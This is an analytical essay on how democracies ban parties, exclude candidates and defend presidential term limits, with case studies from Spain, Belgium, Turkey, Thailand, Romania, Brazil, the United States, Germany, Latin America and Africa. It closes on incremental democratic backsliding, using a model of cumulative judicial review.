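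Batasuna's leaders kept finding other parties to support. One, EHAK, won 12.4% of the vote in the 2005 Basque election, and the Supreme Court dissolved it in 2008. The court excluded two more lists before the 2009 election. One of these, D3M, asked its supporters to use an unofficial ballot paper. The share of spoiled ballots rose from 0.3% to 8.8%, and most of these voters evidently preferred casting an invalid vote to voting for anyone else.

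The excluded lists' absence from the Basque parliament decided who governed. A Socialist became premier with conservative support, ending almost thirty years of nationalist premiers. The Spanish government that had asked the court to exclude the lists was also Socialist, so its party gained the premiership through the exclusion, though the evidence against the lists may have been good.

In February 2011 Batasuna's former supporters presented a new party, Sortu, whose statutes rejected violence, including ETA's. The Supreme Court voted nine to seven against registering it. The Constitutional Court reversed that decision by six votes to five in June 2012, eight months after ETA ended its armed campaign. EH Bildu, the coalition Sortu leads, won 25% of the vote in the 2012 Basque election. In 2024 it won about 32% and as many seats as the largest nationalist party.

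After the ban, people still demanded independence and voted for it, but support for violence ended. The ban deserves some of the credit because it made rejecting violence a condition of returning to the ballot. But French and Spanish police had also arrested one ETA leader after another, and it is impossible to say how much the ban added to the effect of those arrests.

### Vlaams Blok: the name disappeared

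Belgium has no procedure for dissolving a party. A public equality body and a human rights group instead sued three associations that ran and financed the Vlaams Blok, a Flemish separatist party hostile to immigration. In April 2004 an appeal court in Ghent convicted the associations under the anti-racism law. Two months later the party won 24% in the Flemish election, its best result. Belgium's highest court confirmed the conviction on 9 November.

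The conviction put the party's state funding and access to broadcasting at risk, so it dissolved itself on 14 November and re-formed the same day as Vlaams Belang, with the same leaders. Casal Bértoa and Bourne left Belgium out of their comparison because a real ban would have prevented the party from re-forming. The new party still demanded that immigrants go home, but only those who reject European values, which made its official position somewhat more moderate.

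Vlaams Belang's vote fell to 6% in the 2014 Flemish election, mainly because a more moderate nationalist party, the N-VA, had attracted its voters. In 2024 it won almost 23% and came second. The other parties' refusal to govern with Vlaams Belang has done more than the court case to keep it out of power.

### Turkey: the bans taught the parties to adapt

Turkey's Constitutional Court has dissolved several pro-Kurdish parties, including HEP in 1993, DEP in 1994, HADEP in 2003 and the DTP in 2009. It usually cited separatism and links to the PKK, an armed Kurdish group. Each time the members moved to another party, which they had often registered in advance. In 2015 the latest of these parties, the HDP, won 13% of the vote and entered parliament as a party for the first time. A prosecutor applied to close it in 2021, so its candidates ran on another party's list in 2023. The European Court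 of Human Rights has ruled against Turkey over most of these bans.

The bans did not remove the voters or the demand for Kurdish rights, and they disrupted a movement that the state later needed. Before the PKK announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve, politicians from the DEM Party, the HDP's successor, carried messages between the PKK's jailed leader and the government.

The Islamist parties changed much more. After the ban on Virtue, its younger politicians, led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded the AKP, which dropped all talk of Islamic law and promised to take Turkey into the European Union. It won 34% of the vote in 2002 and almost two-thirds of the seats, because few other parties passed the 10% threshold. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to dissolve the AKP, one short of the seven required, so the court cut the party's state funding instead.

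For several years militant democracy seemed to have succeeded, since two bans had produced a moderate party, the AKP. Erdoğan later brought the courts and most of the media under his control through mostly lawful steps. His movement had learned from the bans which statements to avoid, so judges reading the AKP's programme in 2002 would have found little wrong with it. Bourne and Rijpkema describe similar behaviour in Germany, where the AfD presents itself as more moderate while the intelligence service is watching. A ban therefore makes the next party's aims harder to discover.

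### Thailand's dissolutions

Thai courts have repeatedly dissolved parties that win elections. In May 2007 a tribunal set up after a military coup dissolved Thai Rak Thai, the party of the ousted prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, and barred 111 of its leaders from politics for five years. The party's successor won the next election, but the Constitutional Court dissolved it too in December 2008, which brought down the government.

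The next target was Future Forward, a young reformist party that had won 81 seats in 2019. Its founder had lent it 191 million baht, about $6 million. The court treated the loan as an illegal donation, dissolved the party in February 2020 and banned its executives for ten years.

Its members formed Move Forward, which came first in the May 2023 election with 151 of the 500 seats. Senators chosen by the former military government then blocked its candidate for prime minister. The party had campaigned to soften the law on insulting the monarchy, which carries up to fifteen years in prison. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the system of government. The Election Commission asked the court in March to dissolve the party, and on 7 August the judges unanimously did so and banned eleven of its executives from politics for ten years.

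Move Forward proposed to amend an ordinary criminal statute by a vote in parliament. The proposal would probably have satisfied the European test in *Refah*, since many democracies have no such law.

The party's remaining 143 deputies regrouped within two days as the People's Party. In September 2025 they helped make the conservative Anutin Charnvirakul prime minister in return for an early election and a referendum on a new constitution. In the election of February 2026 the People's Party came second to Anutin's Bhumjaithai party, while most voters in the referendum supported drafting a new constitution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has also pursued 44 former Move Forward deputies for sponsoring the bill on the monarchy, and they could be banned for life from standing for election. Voters have so far continued to support the party under each new name, but every dissolution removes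 its most experienced leaders.

### Excluding candidates and cancelling elections

Excluding a candidate who is the favourite to win can matter as much as banning a party, though it seems milder because the party and its voters stay in the contest. The rules in six recent cases differed widely.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Time taken | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's election, 2024 | Undeclared funding and online manipulation | Constitutional Court, on its own initiative | 12 days after the vote | Until a new election |
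| Călin Georgescu, 2025 | Conduct in the cancelled election | Electoral bureau, then Constitutional Court | 4 days after he registered | One election |
| Marine Le Pen, 2025 | Embezzlement | Criminal court | About 10 years from first inquiry | 5 years |
| Jair Bolsonaro, 2023 | Abuse of office to discredit the voting system | Electoral court | 11 months after the speech | 8 years from the 2022 election |
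| Donald Trump, 2023–24 | Insurrection after swearing to support the constitution | Colorado's courts, then US Supreme Court | 6 months from lawsuit to final ruling | For life, unless Congress lifts it |
| AfD candidates, 2026 | Doubts about loyalty to the constitution | Local election committees | About 5 weeks, with urgent court cases | One election |

#### Romania

Georgescu, a far-right independent whom pollsters had barely noticed, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president published intelligence summaries describing a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. On 6 December the court cancelled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the second round.

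Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, which was a real problem to investigate. But the judges acted without an application from anyone and relied partly on secret intelligence, so he had no proper chance to answer it. Romanian journalists later reported that tax investigators had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to money from the National Liberals, a party in government. In January 2025 the Venice Commission warned that a court should cancel an election only in exceptional cases, on evidence that violations may have affected the result, and that intelligence alone is not enough.

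In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the repeat election, reasoning from the earlier annulment that he had failed to respect democratic rules. The Constitutional Court agreed. No criminal court had convicted him. George Simion, who led another far-right party and promised to bring Georgescu into government, won 41% in the first round in May but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest. In September prosecutors charged Georgescu with taking part in a plot against the constitutional order, which he denies. The annulment may have kept him out of office, but it did not reduce the far-right vote.

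#### Marine Le Pen

On 31 March 2025 a Paris court convicted Le Pen, the leading figure in France's far-right National Rally, of using European Parliament money to pay party staff. It sentenced her to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and barred her from standing for five years. The offence did not concern her opinions, and the court convicted more than twenty other people in the same case. Prosecutors had gathered evidence for years, and the judges were independent of the government.

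The dispute is mostly about timing. French sentences normally take effect only after an appeal, but the judges imposed Marine Le Pen's ban on running for office immediately, partly because they thought electing someone convicted of embezzlement would disturb public order. That reason is weak, since voters may know about a conviction and still want the candidate. The appeal court heard the case in January and February 2026 and scheduled its judgment for 7 July, nine months before the presidential election due in April 2027. The early hearing was important because an acquittal after the election would have come too late for her to run. By late 2025, her deputy, Jordan Bardella, was polling at least as well as she was.

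#### Jair Bolsonaro

In July 2022 Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, summoned foreign ambassadors to his residence and told them, without evidence, that the country's voting machines were unreliable. State television broadcast the speech. An opposition party complained, and in June 2023 the electoral court voted five to two to bar him from running for office until 2030. The ban was a response to a single filmed, public act for which he had used the resources of his office.

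In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election, and he began serving the sentence that November. The conviction extends his exclusion by decades. One of the judges, Alexandre de Moraes, had also presided over the electoral court in 2023 and was, according to the prosecution, a target of the plotters. The evidence was strong, but it would have been wiser to give the case to a judge who was not an alleged target. In December 2025 Bolsonaro endorsed his son Flávio for the presidency.

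Brazil's rules had earlier kept Bolsonaro's main opponent out of the 2018 election. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was leading the polls when the electoral court excluded him over a corruption conviction, and Bolsonaro won. In 2021 the Supreme Court annulled the conviction and found that the trial judge, who had meanwhile served as Bolsonaro's justice minister, had been biased. Lula won in 2022, but the annulment could not restore the choice voters should have had in 2018.

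#### Trump v. Anderson

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US constitution, ratified in 1868, bars from office anyone who swore to support the constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Six Colorado voters used it to challenge Trump's candidacy. In December 2023 the state's supreme court ruled by four votes to three that his conduct before and during the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 disqualified him.

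On 4 March 2024 the US Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Trump v. Anderson*. All nine justices held that a single state may not enforce the clause against a presidential candidate, because the candidate might then be on the ballot in some states but not others. Five added that enforcing it against federal candidates requires legislation by Congress. The court did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

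Trump won the election that November. The clause still has a clear trigger, and two-thirds of each chamber can vote to lift the bar. But no one can effectively seek or enforce the bar until Congress passes a law, and a candidate popular enough to be dangerous will usually have many allies there.

#### Lower Saxony

In Lower Saxony, candidates for mayor and other leading local posts must guarantee that they will always defend the free democratic basic order. The requirement is old, but on 28 April 2026 the state parliament made it easier to apply, with the votes of the governing Social Democrats and Greens (Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Praktische Umsetzung des Gesetzes zur Änderung des Niedersächsischen Kommunalwahlgesetzes*, 2026). If there are factual grounds to doubt a candidate's commitment, the authority that supervises local government now examines the candidate and may use intelligence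 findings. Local election committees still make the final decision (Niedersächsisches Innenministerium, *Landtag beschließt Änderung des Niedersächsischen Kommunalwahlgesetzes*, 2026).

In April, Stephan Bothe, an AfD deputy, asked in committee why a body that reviews the legality of local administration should examine candidates. The parliament's legal adviser conceded that the arrangement was unusual, according to minutes of the Niedersächsischer Landtag (2026). In July, an election committee used the new procedure to keep Bothe off the ballot in Lüneburg. The interior ministry admitted that such exclusions had not happened in this form before, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Diese AfDler wurden von der niedersächsischen Kommunalwahl ausgeschlossen*. n-tv's *AfD-Bewerber ausgeschlossen* (2026) reports that two constitutional lawyers reached opposite conclusions about the exclusions.

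The committees excluded four of the AfD's 2,700 candidates (n-tv, *4 von 2.700*, 2026). This proportion probably understates how often the loyalty test led to exclusion, because the test applies only to the top posts and most of the 2,700 were probably standing for council seats. On 4 September, nine days before the vote, three of the four lost their urgent cases in the highest court available (n-tv, *Drei AfD-Politiker endgültig nicht zur Wahl zugelassen*, 2026). A full review has to wait until after the election.

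The most recent account is *Gesinnungswillkür?* (2026), published on 9 October by ZUERST!, a far-right magazine sympathetic to the four men. In it, their lawyer, an AfD member of the Bundestag, demands that the authorities declare the elections invalid and repeat them. He argues that the committees counted party membership against the candidates although the Constitutional Court has not banned the party, and that the remarks the committees cited prove too little. If the authorities refuse, the four have a month to sue.

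They may well lose, since courts upheld the exclusion of two AfD mayoral candidates in other states in 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Der Ausschluss von AfD-Bürgermeisterkandidaten vor der Wahl* (2025) describes the outcomes as convincing but the subject as democratically sensitive. The last court to hear the case of one of the two, Joachim Paul in Ludwigshafen, rejected it four days before the election, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ausschluss von AfD-Kandidaten im Spannungsverhältnis zwischen wehrhafter Demokratie und passivem Wahlrecht* (2025). About 9% of the ballots were invalid, a smaller version of the protest in the Basque Country.

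A fair judgment in court would not cure the weakness of the first decision, which is that parties already established in an area propose the members of its election committee. A bill in Lower Saxony's state parliament called for a truly independent body to examine loyalty, on the grounds that such a committee can exclude newcomers for political reasons. The intelligence office that supplies the evidence belongs to the interior ministry, which a Social Democrat leads. This process has much weaker safeguards than a ban on the AfD, which six constitutional judges would have to approve, although excluding a mayoral candidate is also a much smaller sanction.

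### Telling defence from abuse

On paper, Thailand's procedure is stricter than Lower Saxony's because a separate commission applies, a court decides and the law sets the penalty. But the former military government had appointed the bodies that approved most of the judges and commissioners, so their formal separation from the politicians did little to make them independent. Independence depends on who appoints the body that applies and the body that decides, and on whether either gains from the result. The Spanish government of 2009 did gain from the result it applied for, which is tolerable only because the judges did not depend on the government.

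The next safeguard is to require proof of specific conduct. A court could examine Bolsonaro's speech and Batasuna's dealings with ETA, and other politicians could avoid similar acts. Doubts about a person's loyalty are much harder to disprove. But a neutral-sounding ground for exclusion can also be abused. Turkey requires presidential candidates to have a university degree, and in March 2025 Istanbul University annulled the degree of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the city's mayor and Erdoğan's strongest rival. Police detained him the next day on corruption charges. Useful checks are whether the authorities apply the same rule to their allies and whether they discovered the offence only when the candidate became popular.

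The length of a sanction should match its purpose. A bar of five or eight years covers one or two elections and lets voters reconsider the person later. A lifetime ban for sponsoring a bill that failed long ago serves no defensive purpose. A party also needs a way back into politics that depends on its own behaviour. Sortu had one when it rejected violence, though Spain's Constitutional Court allowed the party by only one vote. A pro-Kurdish party in Turkey could not tell what it would have to give up, other than its reason for existing.

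These safeguards take time, and elections have fixed dates. Romania's judges acted within days on poor evidence, while the French courts had good evidence but took ten years, reaching a verdict only two years before an election. States could ease this conflict by requiring candidates to register earlier, for example six months before the vote, so that a court could hear witnesses and an appeal before ballots were printed. Where that is impossible, letting a doubtful candidate stand for local office is usually safer than excluding them, because courts and higher authorities can still supervise the office. The presidency is a harder case, since a president who wins unlawfully may soon control the people who would have to remove him.

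## Presidential term limits and the ways around them

A term limit can be applied by counting terms, whereas a court that excludes a candidate for disloyalty or fraud has to weigh evidence, often only weeks before an election. The Bulwark, an American political magazine, contrasts the insurrection clause at issue in *Trump v. Anderson* with the Twenty-Second Amendment, under which it matters only whether a candidate has already won two presidential elections. Nobody applying a term limit has to prove what the president believes or intends, and any voter can check the result.

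Presidential term limits exist because each victory makes the next one easier for a president who controls state money, broadcasting and appointments. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe the limit as a precommitment by which a country gives up the option of keeping a popular leader. Alexander Hamilton feared that such limits would invite mischief by ex-presidents, and later critics object that they take a choice away from voters. Ginsburg and colleagues answer by treating the limit as a default rule, which a president can overcome by winning enough support to amend the constitution. Their answer holds only if the amendment procedure still measures support accurately after the president has spent eight or ten years in office.

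### What the rule counts

Ginsburg and colleagues examined 428 constitutions since 1789 that gave the head of state a fixed term, and found that over 60% limited the number of terms. The most common rule, found in 27% of the 428, let presidents serve several terms but not two in a row. Another 20% allowed two terms in a lifetime, and 8% allowed two in a row and then required a break. Only 18 constitutions restricted presidents to one term in a lifetime.

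*Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues that presidents are more likely to obey a ban on consecutive terms than a lifetime ban, because they can hope to return. The break also gives other politicians time to build their own support. Both advantages depend on the president really giving up power during the break, which Vladimir Putin did not do in 2008.

Small differences in the wording of term limits create ways around them. The Twenty-Second Amendment forbids anyone to be elected president more than twice, or more than once after serving over two years of somebody else's term. A vice president who takes over with exactly two years left can therefore serve ten in all. Because the amendment limits only how many times someone can be elected, some lawyers conclude that a two-term president could become vice president and take over when the new president resigned. The Twelfth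 Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible" for the presidency from the vice presidency, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes someone who can no longer be elected president. The question became a practical one when the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term, as Mulholland recounts in a law review article on constitutional loopholes.

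### How often presidents try to stay

Ginsburg and colleagues compared constitutional limits with when leaders since 1875 took and left office. Many leaders left early because they lost an election, died or fell to a coup. Of the 352 who reached the end of their permitted time, 89 (25%) tried to stay and 71 succeeded. The researchers applied the limit in force when each leader first took office, so they also counted presidents who changed the rule and then obeyed the new one.

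Leaders who had taken office in a democracy overstayed their term limits in 15 of 160 cases (9%), compared with 56 of 192 (29%) elsewhere. This does not show that term limits protect democracy, since leaders in democracies tend to obey other rules too. Leaders who overstayed by amending the constitution typically gained about four extra years, those who replaced it six, and those who suspended it ten.

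*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018 when a president's time in office ran out. It counts 60 attempts to evade the limit, including six meant to benefit a former or future president. Those attempts amount to 26% of the occasions, and Dixon and Landau also put the figure at roughly 25%, though the article itself gives it as about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. None of the 60 involved simply ignoring the constitution, which nine earlier leaders had done.

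| Main method, 2000–2018 | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a controllable successor | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| All methods | 60 | 40 |

Popular resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Zambia and Nigeria the president's own party turned against the plan, and in Colombia a court stopped it. Courts helped presidents more often than they stopped them, and played a part in 30% of the successful attempts. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents of an overstaying president may do better to build a broad protest movement than to rely on judges.

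The figures support this advice less firmly than they seem to, because presidents choose their methods. All 16 who tried to abolish the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. This is probably because only very powerful presidents attempt abolition, as the researchers suggest, rather than because abolition is easier to achieve. Similarly, a president who expects an independent court to block an amendment may never propose one, and no dataset can record the attempts that courts deter in this way.

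### Amending the limit in stages

Tajikistan removed its limit in two steps. The peace agreement that ended its civil war in 1997 restricted the president to a single seven-year term, to give the defeated Islamist opposition some chance of office. President Emomali Rahmon was therefore due to leave in 2006. A referendum in 2003 allowed two terms and reset his count, and another in 2016 let him run indefinitely. Uganda abolished its term limit in 2005. President Yoweri Museveni then faced an age limit of 75, which parliament abolished in 2017.

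A president who fails to abolish term limits can also fail to win a single extra term. In July 2002 a bill to abolish term limits in Malawi fell three votes short of the required two-thirds. President Bakili Muluzi's allies soon proposed allowing just one extra term. By then religious groups, students, business people and foreign donors had begun to work against him, and opposition parties that had supported the first bill rejected the second, which never left committee.

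In Paraguay, President Horacio Cartes's party changed the Senate's procedural rules in 2017 to help an amendment through, much as the Nazis had rewritten the Reichstag's standing orders in 1933. The Senate passed the amendment, but protesters set fire to the Congress building, and one person died in the protest. The Catholic Church also opposed the plan, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run. Because an amendment has a specific text and date, people who agree on little else can resist it together.

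### Restarting the count

A president who cannot amend the term limit may argue that some years already served do not count. Burundi's 2005 constitution provided for a president elected "by universal direct suffrage" to a term renewable once. Parliament, however, chose the first president, Pierre Nkurunziza, under a special transitional article. In 2015 the Constitutional Court accepted that his first five years therefore did not count toward the limit. The court's vice president had fled the country shortly before the ruling, saying he had received death threats.

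Presidents can make a more general version of the argument when their country adopts a new constitution. Bolivia's constitution of 2009 allowed two consecutive terms, and Evo Morales, president since 2006, won elections in 2009 and 2014. The drafters had foreseen the evasion and included a transitional clause stating that earlier terms would count. But the clause depended on the judges who applied it, and in 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that Morales's first term did not count, reasoning that Bolivia had refounded itself as a new state. Versteeg and colleagues write that the legality of his 2014 candidacy was never seriously in doubt, which is too generous given the transitional clause.

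A president who persuades a court to let him run again may still lose the election. Senegal's Constitutional Council allowed Abdoulaye Wade to run again in 2012 because his first term had begun under an older constitution. Voters angry about the ruling united behind Macky Sall, and Wade conceded defeat.

### Re-election as a human right

Morales asked voters in February 2016 to let him run again, and they narrowly refused. His supporters then took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal. Bolivians elect its judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of a legislature that Morales's party dominated.

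In November 2017 the tribunal set the limit aside. It relied mainly on the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to stand for election and lists the grounds on which a state may regulate it. The list includes age, residence and criminal conviction, but not previous service as president. Since Bolivia's constitution gives priority to treaties that protect rights more generously, the judges held that the treaty overrode the limit. They added that the constitution's drafters had wanted unlimited re-election and had accepted a limit only as a political compromise. On that reasoning, judges could set aside almost any negotiated clause.

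Nicaragua's Supreme Court had accepted a similar claim from President Daniel Ortega in 2009, calling the limit his "political death". But a term limit is a rule about an office, not a punishment for a person. Former presidents keep their vote, their freedom of speech and usually the right to hold other offices, and everyone else gains a better chance of becoming president.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has the final say on the convention, contradicted the Bolivian tribunal in June 2021, in an advisory opinion that Colombia had requested. The court concluded, by five votes to two, that indefinite presidential re-election is not an independent human right, that states may prohibit it, and that allowing it is incompatible with representative democracy under the convention. The opinion came too late to affect Morales's bid for a fourth term. He had claimed victory in the disputed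 election of October 2019 and resigned three weeks later, after mass protests and after the army commander called on him to step down.

But in December 2023 Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal changed course, relying on the opinion to hold that nobody may serve more than two presidential terms, consecutive or not. Morales could not stand in the 2025 election, and around a fifth of voters cast invalid ballots after he urged them to. The judges had little credibility as defenders of rotation in office, since they had just extended their own expired terms. Their ruling also helped the sitting president, Luis Arce, who had become Morales's rival.

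A regional court can do more if it hears the case itself. Guyana's appeal court struck down a two-term limit in a case brought on behalf of a former president, reasoning that parliament could not impose such a limit without a referendum. The Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's highest court of appeal, reversed the decision in 2018. It noted that the limit had come from wide national consultation, not from a party trying to control who could run.

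### A successor who gives the office back

Russia's constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms, so in 2008 Putin supported Dmitry Medvedev for the presidency and became his prime minister. Later that year an amendment lengthened future presidential terms from four years to six. Putin returned as president in 2012 without breaking the term limit, so a court that only counted terms would have had no grounds to object.

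In 2020 Russia combined this manoeuvre with a reset. It deleted the word that had restricted the limit to consecutive terms, so that future presidents could serve only two terms in a lifetime, but it also disregarded the terms that Putin and Medvedev had already served. The reform looked stricter on paper but allowed Putin to remain in office until 2036.

Presidents who try to keep power through a handpicked successor fail more often than they succeed, because the successor acquires the powers of the office. The plan can also fail at the election. In Kenya in 2002, Daniel arap Moi chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta, saying that he could be guided. Senior politicians whom Moi had passed over joined the opposition, which defeated Kenyatta.

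### Honduras and the automatic loss of office

Honduras had perhaps the strongest protection of all. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one four-year term in their lifetime, and Article 374 prohibited amending that limit. Under Article 239, officials who broke the limit, proposed changing it or supported such a proposal would immediately lose their posts and be barred from public office for ten years. Under another article, advocates of re-election could lose their citizenship. These rules seemed to close the two-step route around an eternity clause, since even proposing the first step was an offence.

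The test came under President Manuel Zelaya, who took office in 2006 and later called for an assembly to write a new constitution. He planned a non-binding vote for 28 June 2009 on whether to hold a referendum on the assembly alongside the November general election. His opponents said he wanted to remain in power. Zelaya never admitted this, and pointed out that voters would choose his successor on the same day they decided on the assembly. He continued with plans for the June vote after courts declared it illegal.

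Early on 28 June soldiers arrested Zelaya on a judicial warrant. They exceeded the warrant by flying him to Costa Rica, although the constitution forbade expelling any Honduran. That afternoon Congress accepted a resignation letter that he denied writing, issued a decree deposing him, and made its own president, Roberto Micheletti, head of state.

Accounts differ on whether Congress used the automatic clause. Landau, who had advised the Honduran truth commission, states in *Honduras* (2015) that Congress removed Zelaya for violating Article 239. Cassel examines the decree's text in *Honduras* (2009), an article for the American Society of International Law, and finds that it cited many provisions but not that one. Zelaya's opponents invoked the clause only afterwards. Cassel's account is more convincing on this point because he goes through the articles the decree cited.

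Honduras's Congress had no clear power to remove a president, but it acted without waiting for a trial. A confidential cable from the U.S. Embassy in Tegucigalpa explained that Honduras had repealed the relevant provision in 2003 and left removal to the courts. The Law Library of Congress' *Honduras* (2009) also discusses the Supreme Court's authority over cases against a president.

A contributor to I-CONnect, a blog on comparative constitutional law, defended part of the outcome, finding the wording of Article 239 fairly clear and noting that a true coup would probably have installed a military ruler. But the clause did not specify who could bring a case under it or who would decide that case. Cassel asks when Zelaya would have stopped being president if the clause took effect automatically, what evidence would have been enough, and who would have settled the matter if Congress and the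 courts disagreed. The clause also lost the main advantage of a term limit, which is that anyone can count a president's terms. Hondurans instead had to decide whether a vote about a constituent assembly was secretly a proposal for re-election.

In December 2012 Congress removed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, again without any power to do so, after they had struck down a law on purging the police. Juan Orlando Hernández of the National Party, then the president of Congress, became president of the country in 2014.

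A former president and fifteen National Party legislators then asked the reshaped chamber to set the limit aside. The chamber agreed in April 2015, holding that the ban on re-election and the penalties for questioning it violated free speech, equality and the voters' freedom of choice. The judges reasoned that human rights treaties had already bound the drafters of the 1982 constitution. They added that the ban might once have been necessary, but that Honduras had since held a series of successful elections.

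The judges' objection to punishing people for advocating a constitutional change was sound, but they could have struck down the penalties and kept the term limit. Landau points out that courts usually invalidate amendments to protect a constitution's original core, whereas these judges invalidated part of that core. Many of the politicians who had justified Zelaya's removal by saying the limit was sacrosanct now welcomed its end. Hernández ran again in November 2017 and won, although the Organization of American States considered the vote so irregular that it called for a new election.

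### Colombia's refusal of a third term

Colombia's 1991 constitution limited presidents to one term and had no eternity clause. In 2004 Congress amended it so that Álvaro Uribe could seek a second term. The Constitutional Court approved the change in 2005, reasoning that elections would remain free and that the institutions supervising the president would keep their powers. Uribe won again in 2006, and his supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on a third term.

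On 26 February 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped the referendum on allowing President Álvaro Uribe to seek a third term. Seven of the nine judges found serious faults in the procedure, including the financing of the signature campaign. Five judges also held that a third term would replace the constitution instead of amending it, which only a constituent assembly could do. The constitution had staggered the terms of the central bank's directors, senior judges and other officials so that no single president would choose most of them. Twelve years in office would have given Uribe influence over nearly all these appointments. The judges therefore considered the combined effect of adding a second and a third term, instead of asking whether a third term differed much from a second.

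Uribe was extremely popular, but he accepted the ruling. His preferred successor, Juan Manuel Santos, won the presidency and soon broke with him. In 2015 Congress restored the single-term limit.

Versteeg and colleagues found no court other than Colombia's that had stopped an attempt to evade term limits between 2000 and 2018. Niger's Constitutional Court tried in 2009. It had a stronger text to rely on than Colombia's court did, because a written clause made the limit unamendable, but President Mamadou Tandja was not willing to obey the judges, as Colombia's president had been. He replaced them, held his referendum anyway and stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him in February 2010.

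### El Salvador, from a new court to no limit

Several articles of El Salvador's 1983 constitution prohibited immediate re-election. One barred amendments to the rule that presidents must alternate in office, and another took away the political rights of anyone who promoted re-election. In 2014 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber ruled that a president must wait ten years before returning to office.

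Nayib Bukele won the presidency of El Salvador in 2019, and his party took 56 of the 84 seats in the legislature in February 2021, exactly two-thirds. On 1 May, the first day of the new session, the legislature dismissed and replaced all five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general. In September the new judges ruled that a sitting president could seek a second consecutive term if he gave up his duties six months before it began. They reinterpreted "immediately preceding" in the eligibility rule to refer to the presidential period before Bukele's own. Bukele took leave in late 2023, left an aide in charge and won about 85% of the vote in February 2024.

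The next obstacle was the amendment procedure, which required one legislature to approve an amendment and the next, after an election, to ratify it. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature approved an exception under which a single legislature could do both with three-quarters of the votes. The new legislature, where Bukele's party held 54 of 60 seats, ratified the exception in January 2025. On 31 July it used the exception to pass and ratify an amendment in one evening, by 57 votes to three. The amendment allows indefinite re-election, lengthens terms from five years to six and abolishes the second round of presidential elections. It also ends Bukele's current term two years early, in 2027, so that he can stand again sooner.

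Bukele replied to his critics that most developed countries let their heads of government run as often as they like. Many do, but these are mostly prime ministers, whom parliament can dismiss at any time, while a president with a fixed term normally stays until it ends. Bukele was popular, partly because murders had fallen steeply, and he might have won a fair referendum on re-election. But by the time the legislature openly abolished the limit, his party had already replaced the judges who could have objected and removed the requirement to wait for an election before making the change.

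### Denying the benefit to the incumbent

Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that a rule applying any extension only to later presidents might be a better safeguard than Honduras's automatic clause. Bolivia had such a rule in 1880. The rule lets a country loosen a limit it finds too strict, but removes the incumbent's personal reason for doing so. Rwanda did the reverse in 2015, when it shortened future terms but gave President Paul Kagame an exceptional extra term. He could then serve two more and stay until 2034.

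Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution requires a referendum to extend a term limit, and nobody who has already held the office may benefit from the extension. In February 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to lengthen presidential terms from five years to seven, which would let President Emmerson Mnangagwa stay until 2030 instead of 2028. The bill would also have parliament choose the president. Its supporters argued that these rules did not apply, because the bill changed the length of a term but kept the two-term maximum. That argument is hard to reconcile with the constitution's text, which defines a term-limit provision as one that limits the length of time a person may hold public office.

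## Hungary and Poland: change by small legal steps

El Salvador's popular legislature followed the procedure then in force when it voted in July 2025 to abolish the term limit, so a court that looked only at that vote would have missed the earlier steps that made it possible. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party in Hungary and the Law and Justice party (PiS) in Poland also moved in stages, but they changed the courts, the electoral system and the media together.

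In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg call this pattern constitutional retrogression, which they define as the simultaneous decay of competitive elections, freedom of speech and association, and the rule of law. They consider the American constitution's safeguards against it weak, and think the outcome depends more on political leaders and popular resistance.

### Eight cuts of six points

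Suppose a country's checks on its government add up to 100 points, and a guardian blocks any bill that removes more than 10. A bill that removed 48 points would fail. But if the government passed eight bills that each removed 6 points, the guardian would correctly approve every one, and the country would be left with 52 points. Lowering the limit to 5 would not help much, because the government could do the same damage with twelve bills that each removed 4 points, and the guardian would also block more harmless reforms.

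Under cumulative review, the guardian adds the cuts together. If it blocks any bill that brings the total loss since a fixed date above 25 points, the first four bills pass and the fifth fails, leaving 76 points. The date has to be fixed because a government can outwait a guardian that counts only the past two years. With one cut every seven months, no two-year period contains more than four cuts, or 24 points, and all eight pass in just over four years. But if the date never moved, the guardian would eventually count every reform in a country's history against whoever is governing.

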